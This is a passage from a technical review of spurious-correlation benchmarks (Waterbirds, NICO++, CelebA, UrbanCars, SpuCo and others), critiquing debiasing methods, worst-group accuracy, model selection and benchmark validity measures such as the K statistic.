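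The number of groups may explain this. According to the summary of DFR in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the method needs a group-balanced subset, which SubpopBench takes from the validation set. On Waterbirds, balancing four groups leaves about 530 images, or 265 per class. NICO++ has 60 × 6 = 360 groups. Its builders aimed for 25 validation images per group, or 9,000 in total, but the set has 8,726, so at least 11 groups fall short. If the smallest group had five images, cutting every group to that size would leave 1,800 images, or 30 per class, to fit a last layer with 2,048 weights per class. Five is a guess, because the paper does not report how many images remained. Balancing the 60 classes instead can keep most of each class's roughly 145 images.

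A shortage of data should lower accuracy in every group, not only the worst one. On NICO++, DFR's average accuracy was indeed lower with balanced groups (75.6%) than with balanced classes (82.5%), and both were below ERM's (84.5%).

Yang's team provided better evidence by repeating the comparison on 11 networks with different architectures or pretraining. Balancing classes instead of groups raised DFR's NICO++ score for ten of them and left the other unchanged. The 11 results are not independent, because they share the same test images, but the pattern is hard to attribute to one unlucky training run.

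DFR scores high on Waterbirds without group labels because it trains on validation images, which most other methods use only for choosing a model. The Waterbirds validation set has evenly mixed backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. CelebA's validation set is skewed, and DFR's score there fell by 16.7 points without group labels. The NICO++ validation set even contains combinations of object and context that are missing from the training set. Yang and colleagues did not test how much the other methods would gain from the same extra images.

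The number of groups does not explain every failure of DFR. MIMICNotes has only four groups, defined by gender and by whether the patient died. DFR's worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 6.7% with group labels and 67.3% without. With group labels, it still ranked patients by risk about as well as ERM did, so the retrained layer must have put the cutoff between predicting death and predicting survival in the wrong place. The cause is harder to establish because MIMICNotes is one of the datasets for which the paper reports conflicting scores.

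### How few images decide a NICO++ score

Each NICO++ group is supposed to have 50 test images. Without group labels, CRT scored 33.3% on its worst group in all three runs, and plain reweighting scored 25.0% in all three. Neither score is possible with 50 images, because 33.3% would require 16.7 correct answers and 25.0% would require 12.5. The worst groups in those runs must have been smaller, which fits the test set having 17,483 images instead of the 18,000 expected.

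The dataset's split reserves 25 images of each group for validation and 50 for testing, and removes from training any group with fewer than 75 images. A group with fewer than 50 test images therefore has no training images. In these cases, the headline score measures performance on a few images of an unseen combination, and the dataset's 62,657 training images affect it only indirectly.

Judging by the scores, the groups seem to contain only a handful of images, though their exact size is uncertain. With group labels, four methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three runs. This would be unlikely unless the group had very few possible scores, as it would with five or ten images. In a group of ten, each image changes accuracy by 10 percentage points, and an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of 15 points.

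Taking the minimum over 360 groups adds to the problem. Even if every group had 50 test images and a model's true accuracy were 84% in each, its worst group would typically score about 68% by chance alone.

The resulting ranking can mean very little. With group labels, CRT has the highest worst-group accuracy on NICO++ (43.3%) and ReWeightCRT has the lowest (23.3%), but their average accuracies are nearly the same, at 85.2% and 85.0%.

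### Selecting models on the test set

For the scores with group labels, Yang and colleagues selected models on the test set to show the best each method could do. This favors methods whose results vary a lot between settings, and it inflates scores most when the worst group is small.

Bell and colleagues reran the benchmark with the same software, also with group labels throughout, but selected models on the validation set. Eight datasets allow a comparison of the winners:

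| Dataset | Best method, selected on test set | Best method, selected on validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR, 91.0% | LISA, 87.0% |
| CelebA | DFR, 90.4% | DFR, 87.8% |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7% | Group DRO, 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO, 76.0% | Group DRO, 75.6% |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9% | ReSample, 80.0% |
| ImageNetBG | Mixup, 82.4% | CRT, 78.2% |
| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3% | Focal loss, 37.8% |
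| CheXpert | ReWeightCRT, 76.0% | CBLoss, 75.1% |

ReSample draws each group equally often, and CBLoss is a form of reweighting. The winner stayed the same on only two of the eight datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. Every winning score fell, with the largest drops on MetaShift and NICO++. The selection rule may not explain all of this, since the rerun also drew new hyperparameters and random seeds. Under either explanation, ranking first in one of these columns is weak evidence for a method.

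The clearest example is focal loss, which scored below 14 of the other 18 methods on NICO++ in the original tables but came first in the rerun. Its rerun score of 37.78% is the average of one run at 33.3% and two at 40.0%. ReSample's 35.56% is consistent with two runs at 33.3% and one at 40.0%, so a single run could account for the difference.

### Which flips survive

Most reversals involving NICO++ fail these checks, including the changes in rank of focal loss, CRT and ReWeightCRT. DFR's first place on NICO++ without group labels is also doubtful, because it led ERM by only 3 points. In the tests on 11 networks, DFR beat ERM on three, tied on two and lost on six.

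MMD's lead over ERM on MetaShift is also too small to be meaningful. The MetaShift scores 81.5%, 83.1% and 84.6% recur throughout the tables and match 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65. If the worst group has 65 images, MMD's 3.3-point lead is a difference of about two images.

MMD's collapse on CelebA, by contrast, is far too large to be sampling error on 180 blond men. Selection on the test set cannot explain it either, since that could only have raised the score. The hyperparameter search may partly explain it, because it never set the penalty weight below 0.1, and with a weight of zero MMD would be the same as ERM. On Waterbirds, MMD beat ERM by 14.8 points, so the ranking of the two methods reverses between the two standard datasets. The reversal disappears with Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned ERM, which scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with MMD's 83.9%.

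The ranking of DFR and group DRO appears to reverse between Waterbirds, where DFR led by 12.4 points, and MultiNLI, where group DRO led by 7.5. In Bell and colleagues' rerun, group DRO scored 84.8% on Waterbirds and no method scored above 87.0%, so any lead DFR had was at most 2.2 points. Group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI has held up in several studies, but the ranking only reverses if DFR also clearly leads on Waterbirds.

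Mixup and class resampling also swap ranks between Waterbirds and CelebA, a less well-known reversal that doesn't appear to come from noise or selection. Without group labels, and with models selected on validation data, Mixup beat class resampling 77.5% to 70.0% on Waterbirds, while class resampling won 74.1% to 57.8% on CelebA. Each difference is about three times its standard error, even assuming the two methods' mistakes are independent. The result is also consistent with CelebA's class imbalance. Neither method had its weight decay tuned, so a wider search could still change the order on Waterbirds.

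The reversal between DFR and ERM is the best supported. With group labels and selection on validation data, DFR beat ERM on Waterbirds for all 11 networks. On NICO++, it lost to ERM for eight, tied for two and won for one. DFR's 8.9-point drop in average accuracy there was measured on all 17,483 test images, so tiny groups cannot explain it. A team with group labels could anticipate this kind of failure before training by counting the held-out images per class that would remain after balancing.

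## Testing whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

DFR wins on Waterbirds but loses on NICO++. This could be because the two datasets pose different problems, or because one of them is a poor test of debiasing methods. Bell and colleagues tried to find out which by checking whether each benchmark is valid.

The idea of construct validity comes from the social sciences. A measurement has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. A mathematics exam lacks it if the wording is so difficult that the exam mostly measures reading. Researchers usually have no perfect measure of the concept to compare with, so they look for indirect evidence. One kind is convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same concept agree. For example, two good mathematics exams should rank the same students in much the same order.

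### Three criteria

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark for spurious correlations must meet three conditions:

1. ERM must fail on some group, because otherwise a debiasing method has nothing to fix. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
2. Methods must receive different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
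3. The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones. This is their version of convergent validity.

The last condition requires a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. They argue that this depends on how often the label and the spurious attribute occur together, how easily a network can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label's true features.

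### The K statistic

A common measure of a spurious correlation's strength is the mutual information between the label *Y* and the attribute *A*:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. In the cow and camel example, knowing the ground reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.286, so the mutual information is 0.714 bits.

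The calculation uses only the annotations, not the images. Replacing the ground in every photograph with random static would leave the mutual information at 0.714 bits, even though no network could use the ground any more.

Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with a loss that weights each image inversely to the size of its group. Their statistic compares the two models on the worst group in the test set:

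$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

The numerator is the probability the reweighted model assigns to the group's correct labels, and the denominator is the probability the ERM model assigns to them. If the reweighted model typically gives the correct label for a cow on sand a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.2, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. The formula gives a total over all the images in the group, but the published values are so small that they are probably averages per image.

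To check that K responds to the images, Bell and colleagues added noise to Waterbirds. Noise in the backgrounds lowered K because it made the spurious attribute less useful. Plain gray backgrounds had the same effect, so the drop did not depend on how networks process noise. Noise on the birds raised K because it made the birds harder to recognize and the backgrounds more useful by comparison. None of these image changes affected mutual information. K also rose when they strengthened the correlation between label and attribute, in both Waterbirds and CelebA.

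Mutual information and K also rank the original datasets in opposite orders. Calculated from the group sizes, the mutual information in the training set is about 0.54 bits for Waterbirds and 0.08 bits for CelebA. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA.

K barely changed when Bell and colleagues replaced reweighting with group DRO (the two versions had a correlation of 0.97). When they varied the learning rate or batch size, its correlation with the original values stayed above 0.9. But they always gave both models the same settings, without tuning each one separately. In Idrissi and colleagues' wider search over settings, ERM came within 2.1 points of group reweighting on Waterbirds. If K were calculated from two models tuned that well, it would probably be much lower than 1.32.

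### Which benchmarks pass

Bell and colleagues also built two datasets to check their method. Citybirds, which should behave like Waterbirds, uses the same scripts and group sizes but puts the birds in front of city streets or farmland. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, also with the group sizes of Waterbirds. This dataset should fail, because the continent is the supposed spurious attribute and a simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could not identify it better than chance.

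The convergent validity score measures how quickly a benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark falls as the difference in K grows. It is the slope of a line fitted to those correlations against the difference in K, with the sign reversed. Waterbirds' score of 0.41 means its correlation with another benchmark falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups (points) | Spread of scores across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
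|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
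| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

NICO++ has the lowest K, −0.47, meaning the reweighted model did worse than ERM on the worst group. Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three conditions, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. They treat the rest, including NICO++, as valid.

Both checks came out as intended, since Citybirds has the same K as Waterbirds and Animals vs. Plants fails. The verdicts on the other datasets are less certain, partly because Bell and colleagues set no thresholds. Animals vs. Plants passes the condition on spread across methods with 2.96 points, while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16. On convergent validity, 0.15 passes and 0.03 fails.

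Sampling error is large compared with these differences. Each slope is fitted to at most nine points, and each point is a correlation across about 20 methods. If the true correlation is 0.5, each point has a standard error of about 0.18. That alone would give the slope a standard error of about 0.1, so MetaShift's slope of 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

The case against MultiNLI also depends on comparisons that Bell and colleagues reject elsewhere. They leave CivilComments out of a later test because, they say, K cannot be compared between the image network and the language model they used. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the table, so MultiNLI's slope has to come almost entirely from comparisons with image datasets. MultiNLI easily meets the other two conditions, and group DRO's advantage has been most consistent on it. Bell and colleagues add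 that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI to test debiasing methods, a purpose its builders did not design it for.

Some evidence suggests that a shortcut's difficulty depends on the training procedure as well as the network. The 2026 LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes classifiers trained on texts in which two features always coincide, for example with Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed which feature each classifier had learned. A single strength score per feature predicted which one the classifier learned for 92.4% of pairs when the whole language model was fine-tuned, and for 96.5% when only a linear classifier was trained on its activations. But the scores under the two procedures were only weakly correlated. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one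 of the post's conclusions is wrong, and gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

K may also measure class imbalance. Weighting groups equally also weights the classes equally, so K will be high if the worst group's accuracy is low mainly because its label is rare. CheXpert has a slightly higher K than Waterbirds, although SubpopBench classifies it as having attribute and class imbalance but no spurious correlation. Animals vs. Plants is evidence against this objection, because it has the same three-to-one class imbalance as Waterbirds and a K of only 0.22. But it is an easy task, with worst-group accuracy above 90%, and a rare label could matter more on a harder one.

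Bell and colleagues also compared methods across benchmarks and found that group reweighting, group resampling, group DRO and CRT had high median worst-group accuracy with little variation. Three of these four methods balance the data, which fits Idrissi and colleagues' results. All the methods had access to group labels, so this finding does not help a researcher without them.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

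Researchers often choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest either averaging over only the valid benchmarks, or calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that performed best on the valid benchmark with the closest K.

They tested this advice by treating each image benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also added Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, with 42 classes and geographic region as the attribute. Group DRO had the best average over all benchmarks, and group resampling had the best over the valid ones.

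| New dataset | Group DRO | Group resampling | Best method from closest benchmark | Closest benchmark and its best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% | CheXpert: CBLoss |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% | Citybirds: group reweighting |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% | Waterbirds: LISA |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% | Waterbirds: LISA |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% | Colored MNIST: LISA |
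| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% | MetaShift: group resampling |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% | Citybirds: group reweighting |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% | NICO++: focal loss |
| Average | 71.50% | 72.33% | 71.85% | |

The closest benchmark gives the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. The four outright wins are by 0.19, 0.10, 1.11 and 0.44 points. The 0.19-point win, on CelebA, is equivalent to a third of one image in the blond men group. The largest win is on Waterbirds, where the closest benchmark is a near copy of the dataset, and a practitioner would not have such a copy.

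On average, the closest-benchmark rule does half a point worse than always using group resampling. This is entirely due to MetaShift, where the rule loses by 7.7 points. Without MetaShift, it leads by half a point. The MetaShift loss is weak evidence because it amounts to about five images if the dataset's worst group has 65, as its scores suggest. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer either method.

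Even the closest valid benchmark can be rather far from a dataset. MetaShift's closest was Colored MNIST, 0.62 away in K, with NICO++ almost as near at 0.65. CelebA's closest was 1.04 away. Focal loss is recommended for Dollar Street because it ranked first on NICO++, but a single image in one run may have decided that ranking. The comparison between averaging over all benchmarks and averaging over only the valid ones is also inconclusive. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets (including CivilComments), but if each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, resampling would win at least six about a quarter of the time.

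Even if the rule worked better, few teams would need it. Calculating K requires group labels for the training images and a held-out set, plus a trained ERM model and a trained reweighted model. A team with all of this could train the other three consistently strong methods and compare them on its own data.

K would be unreliable for a team with very few labeled examples, which is also when the team might prefer to trust a benchmark over its own validation set. Delzer and Bender ran most of their experiments with two validation images per minority group. Validation accuracy consistently overestimated test accuracy, and on the more complex datasets it sometimes led to the wrong choice of hyperparameters. A K calculated from so few images would have the same weakness.

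K may be more useful for deciding whether to try a debiasing method at all. Vision models do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, and Dollar Street's low K suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason. The three methods in the table score within 0.6 points of one another on this dataset. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce the regional gap.

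### Agreement caused by shared design

Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity in the table, but they contain the same birds. A method that happens to suit those photographs will do well on both, whether or not it handles spurious correlations well in general. Because the two datasets have the same K, their agreement also raises the slope used as each one's validity score.

In spite of this, they disagree about which of the better methods is best. Bell and colleagues give scores on both datasets for four methods:

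| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 86.98% | 88.52% |
| Group reweighting | 86.68% | 90.50% |
| Group resampling | 85.57% | 88.16% |
| Group DRO | 84.79% | 89.46% |

Three of the six pairs change order, so Kendall's tau is 0. The differences are small enough to be noise. A high correlation across 20 methods can therefore mean that two benchmarks separate good methods from bad ones, but that neither can identify the best.

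CheXpert and Citybirds are a better test because they share no images but have almost the same K. Group reweighting, the best method on Citybirds, scored 73.95% on CheXpert, compared with 75.08% for the best method there. This mildly supports using K to compare benchmarks, although reweighting would also help with CheXpert's class imbalance.

A serious problem with language-model benchmarks is that tests with the same design can rank models similarly even when they are meant to measure different concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that a model's rank for gender bias agreed more with its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than with its rank for gender bias on another. The opposite should hold if the benchmarks measured the two biases as distinct concepts. In a separate analysis of reasoning,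 comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

Desai and colleagues also tested for discriminant validity, which requires measures of different concepts to agree less than measures of the same concept. The popular bias benchmark BBQ failed when scored by accuracy, because its rankings agreed more with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get them wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Worst-group accuracy is open to a similar objection, because a method can raise it on CelebA by handling rare classes better.

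Small test sets can also make disagreement between benchmarks misleading. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that retrieves test questions for a given skill, corrects for this by measuring how well rankings on a full set of questions agree with rankings on a subset. Only disagreement beyond this baseline counts against convergent validity. Some sets of questions on the same skill still produced reversed rankings. A similar baseline for NICO++ would show how much of its disagreement with Waterbirds comes from its tiny groups.

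### Accuracy on the line

Domain generalization benchmarks, such as the datasets in DomainBed, test models on data from a new source. On many of them, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on the new data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models fall near a rising line when one accuracy is plotted against the other.

The pattern is surprising if spurious correlations matter. In the cow and camel example, the ground classifier is slightly better than the animal classifier on familiar photographs and far worse when the proportions reverse. Many researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that such reversals are rare in practice.

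In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues give a different explanation. They derive the conditions under which new data will expose a model's reliance on a spurious attribute, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test.

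Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the positive X-rays in its training data showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so the classifier could rely on the tube. A test set from a new hospital would not expose this shortcut if most of the patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes. The classifier would still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

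No algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. If most of the datasets don't penalize reliance on spurious correlations, methods for removing those correlations had little chance to help, so this result doesn't show that they fail in general. It is still good evidence that they rarely improve accuracy on the kinds of new data in DomainBed.

A benchmark that is misspecified for spurious correlations can still be a useful test of something else. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already distinguished correlation shift, in which the relation between a feature and the label changes, from diversity shift, in which the test data contain new features. It includes a way to estimate how much of each shift a labeled dataset has, and recommends testing methods on datasets of both kinds.

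Some of the missing test cases may be hidden in the existing datasets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and searched the test data for images on which models that are better overall do worse. They used some of the models to choose the images and others to check the result.

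In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), the correlation was −0.60. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining. In PACS, a DomainBed collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the test images.

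Searching for images that good models get wrong also finds mislabeled images, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and Zhang's team point out that the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so their method was not just selecting hard or mislabeled cases. Labeling errors are also unlikely to explain a subset that makes up 77% of a dataset, though they could account for much of a subset as small as the one in PACS. A correlation of −0.60 does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose on the subset, which matters more to a hospital than how consistently they lose it.

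## Newer datasets, and why the old ones remain in use

Waterbirds, CelebA and the original Colored MNIST all have two classes and one designated spurious attribute. Since 2023, researchers have built datasets that relax these conditions.

### Two shortcuts at once

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars because real photographs usually contain several shortcuts. Each image shows a car in front of a city or country scene, with a second object pasted to its right. The label is the type of car, with sedans and hatchbacks labeled urban and trucks and vans labeled country.

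In the training set, the background matches the label in 95% of images, and so does the object, such as a stop sign for an urban car or a cow for a country car. The two match the label independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 7,989 images.

The table gives test accuracy when one or both cues point to the wrong label. When both cues match, ERM gets about 99% right.

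| Method | Attributes with group labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group subsampling | Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group subsampling | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
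| Group subsampling | Both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

With labels for only one shortcut, both methods reduce reliance on that shortcut and increase reliance on the other. This is because balancing the four combinations of car and background makes the background useless for predicting the car. The object still matches the car in 95% of the images in each combination, so it becomes the best remaining shortcut.

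Subsampling also cuts the training set to about 800 images. Labels for both shortcuts split the data into eight groups, and the smallest has about ten images, so subsampling then keeps only about 80. That probably explains its low scores in the last row.

Worst-group accuracy can hide the trade-off. Group DRO with background labels does better than ERM on the worst group, the images where both cues are misleading, but it loses 17 points on images where only the object is misleading. Li and colleagues therefore report the accuracy drop for each shortcut separately.

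Methods that infer the groups have the same problem. After one epoch, ERM's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, they agreed with each on about 71%. The shortcut that JTT corrected depended on how long its first model was trained. With one epoch, JTT reduced reliance on the background and slightly increased reliance on the object. With two epochs, the effects were reversed.

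The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, kept accuracy within 6 points of its overall level in all three cases. It trains separate final layers on images with swapped backgrounds and swapped objects, so users have to know both shortcuts in advance.

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Several debiasing methods appeared to increase reliance on the watermark, but the evidence is weak. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 32 points for JTT, compared with 30 for ERM. The scores suggest that the class has 50 test images, which would make the difference a single image. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from UrbanCars.

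### More classes and slower shortcuts

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced two datasets with four classes each, often known together as SpuCo. SpuCoAnimals has 42,000 training photographs of waterbirds, landbirds, small dogs and big dogs, usually on a background typical of the class. SpuCoSun has 28,092 training images of four types of place, such as recreational and residential. An image generator supplied an object for each scene, and in each class 98.5% of the scenes contain the kind of object usual for that class, such as sports equipment in recreational places.

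SpuCoSun comes in two versions that differ only in the objects. The sports equipment is all golf balls in the fast version, while the slow version uses golf balls, basketballs and tennis balls, which take a network longer to learn. Even the shortcut in the slow version is easier to learn than the type of place. All the methods below used group labels for model selection.

| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, fast version | Worst-group accuracy, slow version |
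|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | Yes | 66.0% | 67.6% |

JTT, SPARE and EIIL all infer groups from an ordinary network's behavior. They averaged 0.3 points less than the three methods with training labels on the fast version, and 6.4 points less on the slow version. Joshi and colleagues explain that when the shortcut takes longer to learn, the network partly uses the true feature from the start, so its early mistakes no longer identify the exceptions. This explanation fits the results for JTT and SPARE but not for EIIL, which did about equally well on both versions.

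They also found that methods struggled more on datasets with more groups. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly 10 on the two datasets with eight groups, and 18 on SpuCoSun, which has 16. The paper acknowledges that the datasets differ in many other ways. Chance also contributes to the gap. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on every SpuCoSun group, the lowest of the 16 measured scores would still typically be about 4.5 points below that.

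Some rankings also changed. SPARE was the best of nine methods on Waterbirds, with 91.6%, but came seventh on both SpuCoAnimals and the slow SpuCoSun. Of the 36 pairs of methods, 10 changed order between Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals, and 13 between Waterbirds and SpuCoSun. The starting network may explain part of these changes, since the experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet for the older datasets and from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, for the new ones.

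Group balancing beat group DRO on all five datasets in the main comparison except CelebA, which agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' results. However, the paper lists identical group balancing results for SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun (69.9% worst-group accuracy and 79.1% average accuracy), so one pair may be a copying error.

The problem with baselines on the older datasets also occurs on newer ones. Joshi and colleagues searched 16 settings per method and got 56.8% worst-group accuracy from ERM on UrbanCars, whereas the original UrbanCars paper reported at most 28.4%.

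### Shortcuts that affect few examples

In Waterbirds, every image has a background that strongly suggests one label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real biases are usually weaker and affect fewer examples. Their evaluation framework, also known as RDBench, describes a bias with two numbers. The magnitude of a feature *a*, such as a water background, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with that feature:

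$$\rho_a = \text{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big)$$

A feature's magnitude is zero when the feature carries no information about the label. Prevalence is the share of examples that have at least one feature whose magnitude is above some threshold.

In Waterbirds, the magnitude calculated from the training group sizes is 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 100%. In CelebA, the magnitude is 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. Only the men's figure exceeds the threshold, so the prevalence is 42%. Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and 15% for race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores.

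They also show why a prevalence near 100% is unusual. With two labels and two attribute values, both values can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the label it goes with. This is true in Waterbirds, where 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 26% of the backgrounds are water, because the builders chose the backgrounds to match the birds. It is not true in CelebA, where 15% of people are blond and 58% are women.

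Kuang and colleagues tested the consequences by varying the bias in a version of Colored MNIST. The scores are average accuracies on test images without the correlation.

| Bias in the training data | ERM | LfF | LfF with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every image | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
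| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF beats ERM only with the kind of bias found in the standard benchmarks. In the other rows, most images have no informative color, so LfF's deliberately biased network learns to recognize the digits instead. Its loss on those images falls, so LfF gives them little weight when training the second network, even though they are the best examples of the true feature.

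The correction shuffles patches of each image before passing it to the biased network, which destroys the digit's shape but leaves its color. The correction restores most of the lost accuracy, but ERM is still slightly ahead in the last three rows, so a researcher who suspected a rare or weak bias would have had no reason to use either version of LfF.

The evidence that real biases are rare is weaker than the evidence about LfF. It comes mostly from one pair of attributes in each of two datasets, and COCO presumably contains many other correlations that nobody has labeled.

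### Balancing the wrong groups

Waterbirds comes with labels for the attribute that causes the errors. In practice, researchers may see only that a model does worse for some people. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is based on a chest X-ray model that was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were present at different rates in men and women.

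They recreated this situation in four datasets. In the chest X-ray dataset, the label is fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker, and the observed gap is between male and female patients. The pacemaker predicts the label for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. The other three datasets use handwritten digits, CelebA portraits and online comments. They trained models with four debiasing methods, defining the groups in up to 15 ways.

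Grouping by the attribute that only showed the gap, such as sex, gave worse results than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by label and spurious attribute generally helped, and it also reduced the gap between the sexes more than grouping by sex did. The table gives results for group DRO and resampling averaged over datasets, with accuracy and gap measured between groups such as men and women:

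| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Attribute that shows the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Label and spurious attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label and both attributes | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by sex could not help because the training data already contained equal numbers of each combination of sex and label. Resampling them equally left the pacemaker just as predictive. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the unbiased test data. This closeness predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

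Using the wrong groups hurt the two methods in the table by only about a point, well within the variation between runs. The largest loss came from a different method, CFair, which tries to remove group information from the network's features. With the wrong groups, CFair lowered the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by up to 0.14 on the digits. All the models shared the same hyperparameters, and tuning might have prevented some of these losses, so the evidence that the methods fail to help when given the wrong groups is stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

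Errors in the group labels mattered less than the choice of attribute. With the right groups, Group DRO and resampling began to lose accuracy only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, and even then they beat ERM.

### Better pretraining

Most Waterbirds experiments start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The 11 networks that Yang and colleagues compared also differed in their pretraining data. These are worst-group accuracies for one type of vision transformer, with group labels available:

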